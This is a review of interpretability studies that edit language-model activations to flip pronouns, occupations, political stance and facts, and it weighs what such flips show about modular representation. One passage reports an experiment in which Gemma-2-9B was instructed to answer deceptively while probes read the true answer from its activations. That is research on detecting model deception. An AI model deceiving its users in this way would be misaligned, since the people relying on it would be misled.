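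Simpler formulas also do well on that scale. Recency alone scores between 0.86 and 0.99, stereotype between 0.87 and 0.99, and binding between 0.70 and 0.98. Removing binding from the full formula barely changes the fit for most models, so Trinley and colleagues conclude that binding contributes little. But the comparison puts binding at a disadvantage, because it has one weight for all pronouns, while recency and stereotype each have separate weights for "he", "she" and "they". Only those two can therefore absorb a model's general bias toward one pronoun. In OLMo-2-13B, removing binding raises the fit from 0.953 to 0.975, but binding alone also fits better than the full formula, at 0.959. An extra term could do no harm if its weight were zero, so these gains probably come from the fitting process.

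The probabilities come from runs where the researchers replaced the whole residual-stream vector at one layer with the one from the source. A good fit therefore describes how models respond to that swap, and it may or may not carry over to unedited prompts.

### Two copying routes, and the one pair of swapped sentences

Trinley and colleagues also asked which attention heads bring the pronoun to the end of the prompt. They expected two routes. A concept-level route would retrieve the technician together with a pronoun, as both binding and stereotype require. A token-level route would repeat the last pronoun as a word.

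Here they reordered the clauses, so one version of the prompt has the technician's sentence first and the other has the customer's first. They copied each head's output at the last token from one version into the other and ranked the heads by how much this raised the probability of a chosen pronoun, which was the technician's for the concept route and the customer's for the token route. They used 50 prompts per route to find the heads and another 50 to test the effect of setting the top heads to zero together.

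| Model | Concept heads removed | Accuracy | Token heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 21 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 11 | 0.94 → 0.16 | 72 | 0.80 → 0.44 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 11 | 0.80 → 0.16 | 41 | 0.34 → 0.08 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 16 | 0.98 → 0.70 | 61 | 0.68 → 0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23 | 0.98 → 0.86 | 49 | 0.80 → 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 0.88 → 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 → 0.90 |

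(The paper lists the token-level changes for Llama and OLMo-2-7B as +0.40 and −0.36, but its own accuracies give +0.28 and −0.26.)

The concept route seems to exist in most of these models. Removing eleven of its heads ruins the answer in the two smaller OLMo models, while removing eleven random heads causes a drop of at most 0.07. The token route is harder to establish. Removing 72 heads from OLMo-2-1B caused a drop of 0.36, but removing 72 random heads caused a drop of 0.22.

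In Qwen2.5-7B, removing a single token head nearly doubled accuracy. Trinley and colleagues think the recency route competes with the correct answer, so weakening that route makes the model more likely to answer correctly. Their printed example doesn't fit this explanation, because the technician's sentence comes last. The most recent pronoun is therefore also the correct one, and a bias towards recency would help.

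If both columns count the technician's pronoun as correct, the baselines are also the opposite of what recency predicts, because every model did worse when the technician's sentence was next to the question (0.34 to 0.80) than when the customer's was (0.80 to 1.00). The paper doesn't discuss the difference, and the token column may count something else as correct.

This is the closest thing to a reordering test for pronouns, but it identifies heads rather than testing whether an existing edit still works. There seems to be no published experiment that applies a known pronoun-flipping edit to the same clauses in a different order, whether the edit uses neurons, singular directions or learned subspaces.

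### Reordered names and lists

The best evidence about order comes from indirect object identification, a task in which the answer is the name that appears only once. Swapping the first two names doesn't change the answer, so researchers can test whether the model still computes it the same way.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced the computation separately for every prompt. For each attention head, they looked for the signals that make it attend to a particular word. A signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction of the head's query-key matrix. Their prompts combined both name orders with 15 wordings. In GPT-2 Small, the traces split cleanly into two groups, one per name order, and wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, the traces grouped mainly by wording. An edit that still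 works after a change of wording in one model may therefore fail after the same change in another.

GPT-2 uses much of the same machinery for both name orders. The head that copies the answer (layer 9, head 9) is active in both, but the signals it receives at the last token point in partly opposite directions in the two orders. When the answer is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the copying head uses that mark to find the name. When the answer is the first name, it can't have that mark, and the head relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

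A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. But *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found much the same thing with sparse autoencoders. In GPT-2 Small, a feature for "consecutive entities" guides the copying heads when the answer is the second name. A swap along that direction should therefore work with the names in one order and have much less effect with them in the other, though neither study reports this test.

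Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) cover more kinds of change in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They took the 5% of connections that mattered most for each variant of a task as its circuit, then tested that circuit on another variant. They replaced all values outside the circuit with values from a corrupted prompt and scored the circuit by the share of the model's normal logit difference that remained. The circuits worked in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

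Replacing words in a template, supposedly the mildest change, can alter a model's computation more than reordering the prompt does. In the name task, replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" failed both ways in all three models, while none of the nine comparisons between name orders or between active and passive sentences did. On the lettered prompts, GPT-2's circuit for ordinary names kept 56% of the logit difference, compared with 83% for a circuit found on those prompts.

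Position mattered a great deal in another task, where the prompt lists eight objects in eight boxes and asks what one box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first box kept 93% of the logit difference on those questions but only 27% on questions about the eighth. The model has to link an object to a box, much as it has to link a technician to a pronoun, which is a reason to expect pronoun results to hold up less well when clauses about people change places.

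Rai and colleagues also added a clause to the name task ("Mary was talking on the phone"). GPT-2's accuracy fell from about 99% to 68%, but Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 100%. On pronouns, one added sentence lowered the same Llama model's accuracy from 83% to 51%. Since the extra clause didn't hurt Llama on the name task, the competing pronoun probably caused this drop. These results concern circuits, which contain thousands of connections, and an edit along one direction inside a circuit can still work when the circuit as a whole fails to transfer.

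Reordering a prompt can also move the word that an edit targets. De Cao and colleagues edited the second token because their templates always put the profession there, but in another sentence the second token might be "the". In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) address this by labelling parts of each prompt by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" can both count as the subject despite having different lengths. They also show that when a method ignores position, a connection that helps at one token and hurts at another can cancel itself out in the total. On the name task in GPT-2 Small, this cancellation changed 17% of the top-ranked 1% of connections, compared with 4% between random subsets of the prompts. An edit found by role could follow its word to a new position, although the model might use the word differently there.

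### Steering vectors from different prompts

Studies of steering vectors vary the prompt template more than the order. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. Every type had the intended effect on average, but the effect varied widely across individual samples and was often the opposite. Vectors from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, even though no type worked clearly better than the rest.

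So different prompts may not all yield the same direction for such a behaviour. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative training activations pointed in more similar directions, so it is useful to check this before relying on a vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison with 250 training samples and 500 test samples per vector. It again finds no best prompt type, and large differences in reliability within and between datasets. An average shift in the logits can hide many prompts that moved the wrong way, which a flip rate would show.

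### Stance with an argument attached

For political stance, the nearest test adds text to the prompt. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) used two-option questions with one liberal and one conservative answer. They describe 12 topics, but their table lists 13. They tested 126 questions, each in its original form, with a supporting argument, and with a counter-argument. They built the steering vectors from another 874 questions. The added text concerns the same policy as the question, so this test differs somewhat from the pronoun test, where the extra sentence is irrelevant to the answer.

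Two methods were used to steer the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B towards conservative answers. One adds the average difference between activations for opposite answers, and the other adds a vector built from selected sparse-autoencoder features. Gemma gave steadily more conservative answers as the edit grew and never refused. The main change in Llama was more frequent refusals, with an average refusal rate between 5.5% and 10.5% depending on the method and on whether the prompt included an argument. A refusal removes the liberal answer without reversing the stance, so counting every "non-liberal" answer as a flip would overstate the number of flips in Llama.

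Both patterns held when the prompt contained an argument. Steering shifted Gemma's answers more than Llama's, but Gemma's steered answers were also less consistent across the arguments, so its stance depended more on the surrounding text.

Adding an argument to the prompt can change a model's answers substantially without any edit. Kabir and colleagues measure consistency as 1 minus four times the variance of the answers, which is 1 if all answers agree and 0 if they split evenly. A conservative argument lowered Gemma's consistency from 0.76 to 0.00 and Llama's from 0.82 to 0.01. If refusals don't affect the figure, about 94% of Gemma's answers and 95% of Llama's were on one side before the argument was added, and both models split about evenly afterward. Steering Gemma at its most responsive layer moved the probability of a liberal answer between nearly 100% and 45%, so an added paragraph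 can change the answers about as much as the edit. A test of whether a stance edit transfers to longer prompts should therefore compare the edited answers with unedited answers to the same prompts.

Kabir and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to "ideological depth", which combines how readily a model adopts a political position with how many political features it has. They count 7.3 times as many active features per statement in Gemma as in Llama. However, the count includes every feature that responds to a political statement, even if the feature isn't political. The two autoencoders also come from different projects, and Llama's was trained on the base model. The gap may therefore reflect differences between the autoencoders more than political differences between the models.

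Their ablation is a better test. When they set 71 of Gemma's political features to zero, the model refused more often on most topics. This shows that refusals can result from damage to a model's features and need not reflect a safety rule. They don't report zeroing 71 unrelated features, so damage of any kind might also increase refusals.

Nobody seems to have tested a stance edit on reordered text, for example by moving the argument from before the question to after it. Kim et al. and Tam steered from short openings, which have no clauses to rearrange.

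## What a successful flip shows about modular representation

Researchers often take a successful flip as evidence that a model's representations are modular. Ahmad and colleagues, for example, call their pronoun directions "modular, functional building blocks". Whether a flip supports that description depends on what "modular" means, and it can mean at least three things.

### Three claims in one word

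- Separability: one can change the property inside the model without changing any other property of the output.
- Localization: the property sits in a small part of the model, such as a few neurons or one direction.
- Exclusiveness: that part does nothing else.

A property can satisfy one of these claims and fail the others. Suppose that a tiny network stores a subject's gender *g* (+1 for masculine, −1 for feminine) and number *n* (+1 for singular, −1 for plural) in two neurons with the values

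(*g* + *n*, *g* − *n*)

In the two-neuron network, a masculine singular subject gives activations of (2, 0) and a feminine singular one gives (0, −2). Subtracting 2 from both neurons turns the first into the second without changing grammatical number, so gender is separable. But gender uses both neurons, and neither is exclusive to it. Setting the first neuron to zero for the masculine subject gives (0, 0), which erases both gender and number. In terms of directions, however, gender is localized and exclusive, because it lies along the single direction (1, 1), which number doesn't affect. Anyone claiming that a feature is localized or exclusive therefore has to specify the unit they mean, such as neurons or directions.

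Suppose an experiment shows that editing some part X of a model flips a property Y. Each claim needs further premises:

| Claim | What must also be true |
|---|---|
| Separability | The other properties of the output stay the same. The edit works whatever values those properties have. |
| Localization | The model normally uses X to determine Y. The rest of the model can't settle Y without X. |
| Exclusiveness | The model normally uses X to determine Y. Changing X makes no difference to anything else the model does. |

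A successful flip doesn't establish that the model's representation is modular. A score for political stance doesn't measure whether the edit also made the model invent quotations, so it can't show that everything else stayed the same. An edit can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as Makelov and colleagues showed. Even when the model does normally use the pathway, the flip shows only that changing the feature is enough to change the answer. Localization also requires that the model need that feature to produce the answer.

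Exclusiveness is the hardest claim to support because it covers everything the model can do. Testing more tasks makes it more plausible, but a single side effect refutes it.

### Editing the operation, the word and the language

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for separability. It examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on prompts that ask for the opposite of "small" in different languages. The paper divides the task into an operation (finding an antonym), an operand ("small") and a language. The features for the operation and the operand are largely the same in every language, while other features track the prompt's language.

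If these three parts are separable, changing the operation from antonym to synonym should produce another word for "small" in the same language. Changing the operand from "small" to "hot" should produce "cold", and changing the language should translate the answer. Lindsey and colleagues tested each part in a separate experiment and report that they could edit each independently.

The researchers edited groups of features, not single ones. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that replaces the model's MLP neurons with 30 million features across all layers. The researchers grouped features with similar meanings and roles by hand. To suppress a group, they set its features to a negative multiple of their original values, which is a stronger edit than ablation. If a feature has a value of 4, ablation sets it to 0, while a multiple of −1 sets it to −4. Features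 of this kind are normally zero or positive, so no prompt would produce the edited value.

The paper's introductory example shows how specific such edits can be. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppressing the "Dallas" group of features weakened the features for Texas but barely affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model answer with something other than a capital. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the answer became "Sacramento". Some swaps needed larger edits, particularly when the replacement wasn't a US state.

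Some of the agreement between these edits and the researchers' diagrams is automatic, because the method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, and this forces features before that layer to respond as the diagram predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's answers. They chose their feature groups before measuring the effects of the edits, which makes it harder to fit the groups to the results. But they found satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe the published cases as a biased sample. The experiments show that a model can keep properties such as pronoun or stance separable, but not how often it does.

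*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) also reports changing a model's output language by editing a small set of language features in the final layers. Language may be an unusually easy case because a translation can keep the meaning, so a reader can check whether anything else changed. A text that switches from supporting a policy to opposing it also needs different arguments, and it isn't obvious which of those changes count as side effects.

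The RAVEL benchmark, which Huang and others published in 2024, directly tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed without changing others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its tests, which copies part of an activation from a prompt about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris. The model should then place Paris in Japan while still giving the right language and continent for Paris. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, Chaudhary and Geiger found in 2024 that SAEs struggle to separate such factual attributes. An equivalent test for pronouns would change a person's gender and then ask the model about the person's job, age and nationality.

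### One direction behind pronouns and occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) tested whether a language model uses the same information to choose a pronoun and to guess a person's job. Their method, observable propagation, starts from a score the researcher cares about and calculates which direction inside the model affects it.

The score has to be a weighted sum of logits, which they call an observable. For pronouns it is the logit difference between "she" and "he". If *n* is the list of weights and some part of the model multiplies its input *x* by a matrix *W*, the score is

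*n*·(*Wx*) = (*W*ᵀ*n*)·*x*

The vector *W*ᵀ*n* is therefore the direction along which a change in *x* affects the score most. One can calculate it from the weights and repeat the step backwards through several attention heads. For nonlinear parts of the model, Dunefsky and Cohan use the slope at a suitable point instead.

They applied this to GPT-Neo-1.3B, an open model with 24 layers. Their second score was the sum of the logits for "nurse", "teacher" and "secretary" minus the sum for "programmer", "engineer" and "doctor", after prompts such as "My friend [name] is an excellent". At the name, the directions for pronouns and occupations had a cosine similarity of 0.966 on paths that start in an attention head in layer 6, and 0.977 on paths that pass through an earlier MLP layer first. Two unrelated directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions would have a similarity close to zero.

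They also defined a coupling coefficient, which predicts how much one score changes along with another. If *y*₁ and *y*₂ are the directions for the two scores, it is

*C*(*y*₁, *y*₂) = (*y*₁·*y*₂) / ‖*y*₁‖²

If activations of a given length are spread evenly in every direction, those with a first score of *k* have an average second score of *k* times *C*. Real activations aren't spread evenly, but Dunefsky and Cohan checked the prediction on about a million tokens of text, using the "she"/"he" and "her"/"him" scores. In three important heads, the predicted ratios were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.75, and the measured ratios were 0.77, 0.80 and 0.76.

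A small example shows what the coefficient means for an edit. Let the pronoun direction be *y*₁ = (2, 1) and the occupation direction be *y*₂ = (3, 1):

- *y*₁·*y*₂ = 7 and ‖*y*₁‖² = 5, so *C* = 1.4. The cosine similarity is 0.99.
- Adding (4, 2), which is 2*y*₁, raises the pronoun score by 10.
- The same edit raises the occupation score by 4 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 14, which is 1.4 times as much.

If the two scores are linear, the coefficient gives the exact side effect of an edit along *y*₁, not just an average. One can still change the pronoun score alone by moving at right angles to *y*₂. Adding (−10, 30) raises the pronoun score by 10 without changing the occupation score, but this edit is about 31.6 long, compared with 4.5 for the first one. In general, avoiding the side effect multiplies the length of the edit by 1/sin *θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the directions. For cosine similarities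 of 0.966 and 0.977, the edits are about 3.9 and 4.7 times as long. Even when two properties are separable in principle, changing one alone can therefore require an edit so large that it pushes activations outside their natural range.

Dunefsky and Cohan also ran the edit on 300 pairs of prompts, with a man's name in one prompt and a woman's in the other. They moved the activation at the man's name along the occupation direction, first by the natural difference between the two names, which makes the edit an ordinary swap, and then by twice that amount.

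| Average score | Men's names, no edit | Natural size | Twice natural size | Women's names, no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | −2.95 | −0.55 | 4.88 | 5.01 |
| Pronoun | −5.14 | not reported | 4.88 | 5.04 |

At natural size, the edit closed 30% of the gap in the occupation score. At twice that size it closed almost the whole gap, so the model doesn't respond linearly. The same vector, derived from the occupation score alone, also moved the pronoun score nearly all the way to its level for women's names. These results are averages, so they don't give a flip rate, but a shift of 10 in a logit difference is large.

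This result is strong evidence against describing the direction as one for occupations only. It's weaker evidence against exclusiveness in general, because that depends on how one names the property. In ordinary text, the tokens at one end of the occupation direction are mostly women's names and parts of them, and those at the other end include "husband", "brother" and "his". The direction may represent only gender, which later parts of the model use for both pronouns and occupations. Veloso and Schütze found a similar overlap between the neurons for factual and stereotypical gender. As Dunefsky and Cohan warn, editing such a direction to reduce bias about jobs will probably change the pronouns too.

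### Where information is and where edits work

Flipping a pronoun by editing one place in a model does not show that the model stores gender there. Information about a name has to pass through the model before it affects the pronoun. An edit can change that information at the name in an early layer or at the end of the prompt in a late one, and either edit may flip the pronoun.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) examines this problem for factual knowledge. Many earlier studies located a fact with one method and then took a successful edit there as confirmation. Hase and colleagues point out that such an edit doesn't show whether edits work better where the localization is stronger, whether the location is necessary for the change, or whether another location would have worked better. In their experiments, the place where a fact appeared to be stored didn't predict where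 editing it would work. Their edits changed the model's weights, so the finding applies to activation edits only by analogy. But the two kinds of edit are related, since Makelov and colleagues showed that swapping one fact for another in the activations can correspond to a small edit of the weights.

*Decodability is Not Causality* found a similar gap in activations. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. A probe could decode the truth from the model's activations. They then removed different groups of SAE features from layer 20. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The probe's reading changed more when they removed the probe-only features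 (24%) than when they removed the shared ones (5%).

These figures overstate the contrast. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only ones flipped 8.5%. The probe-only features may also look weak because the ranking ignores how active a feature is, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. When the researchers accounted for activity, the flip rate for features chosen from the probe rose from 6.1% to 17.6%.

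The flips also went almost entirely one way. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed from "False" to "True". According to the researchers, the features supply evidence for "True", so removing them leaves "False". This resembles the one-way flip from "woman" to "man" in Gemma-2-2B, and it shows that an edit may control an answer in only one direction.

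The number of features that a property seems to need also depends on the method. Hoang and colleagues used RAVEL to select the features that control a city's country in one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They selected 12,900, 2,828 and 3,654 features from three types of SAE, each with about 65,000 features. The model and layer were the same, so the variation must come from the SAEs and the selection procedure. Only 7,715, 1,167 and 1,750 of the selected features were active in at least eight of the test contexts. These counts are poor evidence of how large the model's own representation is, but they don't support the idea that a property normally has one feature.

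Ablation can provide better evidence of localization than a flip because it can show that particular units are necessary for a task. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) describes 20 recurrent networks trained on Italian, each with 1,300 units. The researchers ranked the units in each network by the effect of removing each one, then removed the top ones together. With three units gone, average accuracy on an agreement task fell to between 52% and 56% when the nouns differed in gender, where guessing would give 50%. Showing that the units are used only for agreement would require testing the damaged networks on unrelated tasks.

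### Components that compensate

Even ablation can mislead when other components compensate for the missing one. If a researcher ablates the "name mover" heads in GPT-2 Small, which copy names, "backup name mover" heads do much of the copying instead. The mask that Ahmad and colleagues trained gave high values to directions in both kinds of head.

Suppose that component A adds 3 to the logit difference between "he" and "she", and that component B adds nothing while A is active but replaces 70% of A's contribution when A is inactive. Ablating A then lowers the logit difference only from 3 to 2.1, which makes A look unimportant. Swapping in A's value from a prompt about a woman instead makes A contribute −3. If B responds only when A is inactive, the logit difference becomes −3 and the answer flips, which makes A look decisive.

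Redundancy can also make a property look more localized than it is. Suppose A and B both always carry gender, and each adds 1.5 to the logit difference. Swapping A alone gives a tie. Doubling the size of the edit takes A's contribution from 1.5 to −4.5 and the logit difference to −3, so the answer flips while B still carries the original gender. Something like this seems to have happened in the tag-question experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, where the components they hadn't edited kept pushing the output towards the original pronoun.

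Compensation can also hide side effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen damaged recipes only when they suppressed the three features together. So a single-feature edit with no visible side effects doesn't show that the feature is used only for the pronoun or stance.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a paradox that damage to a small critical circuit can destroy one specific ability in a highly redundant model. The paper classifies such failures using categories from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. It concludes that language generation relies on a densely entangled and distributed architecture, even though some of the failures correspond to specialized circuits.

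### "Modular" and "not strictly modular"

The same edits can support opposite conclusions, even within one paper. Ahmad and colleagues call their directions modular, but also conclude that transformer computations are "not strictly modular" and that different functions overlap in shared subspaces.

The two statements are compatible if they concern different units. Ahmad and colleagues split head 6 of layer 9 in GPT-2 Small into singular directions. One separates names from actions, with average values of +3.5 for words like "Mary" and −4.4 for words like "went". Another responds most strongly to names, and a third responds to the first token of any text. Each direction might have only one function even though the head clearly has more than one. But they didn't show this for any direction, and they say that telling true causes from correlations remains an open problem for their method. The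 direction for the first token also isn't localized, since other heads have similar ones.

Underneath the wording there is a real disagreement about how a flip comes about. A model might compute gender once and store it in one place that later layers consult, so that an edit there replaces the model's belief about gender. Alternatively, many components might each contribute a little evidence about gender, so that an edit wins by outweighing the rest. Both accounts predict that a strong enough edit will flip the pronoun. They differ on other tests:

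| Test | If one part holds the property | If many parts share it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap that part at natural size | The answer usually flips | The answer moves part of the way |
| Look at the other components after the swap | They follow the new value | Some still favor the old value |
| Repeat the edit in different contexts | The effect stays similar | The effect varies |

On the first test, Dunefsky and Cohan's natural-size edit moved the occupation score less than a third of the way, which favors the account with many parts. It could also mean that they hadn't found quite the right direction, which is always possible when an edit falls short.

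Hoang and colleagues provide evidence on the third test. They removed individual SAE features, each in many contexts, and recorded how all the model's logits changed. Only a few features had one consistent effect. Features for facts, such as a city's country, often had effects that varied in a few directions. Features for operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, mostly had scattered effects, as expected, because the copied word differs each time. A copying feature could therefore be perfectly modular even if it promoted a different word in every context. Pronouns can depend on both kinds of process, since a model may use a fixed association between "Mary" and "she" or retrieve the pronoun the text used for the technician.

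Their results give some support to each side. Each task had only 4 to 78 features for operations, and these didn't overlap with the features for countries. But some of the operation features recurred across several tasks, including copying, applying rules and translation.

### Testing exclusiveness with two edits

Neuropsychologists face the same problem when they infer the function of a brain region from the abilities patients lose when it is damaged. If damage to region A impairs speech but not arithmetic, A may be specific to speech, or speech may be easier to disrupt. Finding other patients in whom damage to region B impairs arithmetic but not speech rules out the second explanation, because speech can't be both easier and harder to disrupt than arithmetic. This pair of results is called a double dissociation. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) reviews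 evidence from brain imaging and people with aphasia that the human language network is highly selective for language.

For edits to gender and number, a double dissociation would look like this:

| | Pronoun gender | Verb number |
|---|---|---|
| Gender edit | flips | stays the same |
| Number edit | stays the same | flips |

Both edits should be about equally strong, since a weak edit would spare the other property anyway. The test also needs a finer measure than right or wrong. Suppose neuron A adds 3 points to the pronoun margin and 1 to the verb margin, neuron B does the reverse, and the model gets a property wrong when its margin drops below 2. Both margins start at 4. Removing A leaves 1 point for pronouns and 3 for verbs, so only pronouns fail, and removing B makes only verbs fail. This is a perfect double dissociation, yet each neuron contributes to both properties. Measuring the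 logit difference would reveal the overlap, because removing A also lowers the verb margin from 4 to 3.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran the closest large experiment in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They tested whole domains of ability, using 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task they found the most important 0.1% of MLP neurons in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then replaced those neurons' activations and measured accuracy on every other task.

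| Neurons from | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The pattern holds in both directions, so this is a double dissociation between domains. The replacement values came from a second version of each problem with a different answer. This makes the test somewhat lenient, because a neuron for grammatical number would have nearly the same value for "86 + 15" and "86 + 16", and replacing it would change nothing. Han and colleagues got similar results with zeros and averages, which largely resolves that concern. However, they measured accuracy, so they could have missed smaller overlaps like the one between neurons A and B.

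A domain is also far broader than the gender of a pronoun. In models this large, 0.1% of the neurons is more than a thousand. The eight language tasks include both subject–verb agreement and gender agreement, and removing the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy on the others by 20.4% on average. If anything, this suggests that grammatical properties share neurons. Several of the tasks are close variants of each other, though, so gender and number could still be cleanly separated despite that average. In GPT-2, which many of the pronoun experiments used, the neurons for language were separate from the rest, but those for the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from one another.

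In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle looked for a broader division between the mechanisms for getting the form of language right and those for using it to reason or recall facts. Han and colleagues summarize the result as some degree of separation.

Lindsey and colleagues found a double dissociation between two groups of features, though only for two properties on one prompt. Suppressing the "Dallas" features changed the state but not the request for a capital, and suppressing the features for a capital did the opposite. This supports separability but is little evidence of exclusiveness, which would have to be tested on many prompts where the Dallas features might have some other function.

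No one seems to have published the crossed test for gender and number, although De Cao and colleagues' pronoun and verb edits would suit it. Applying each edit to the other's prompts and recording the logit differences would fill in all four cells of the table.
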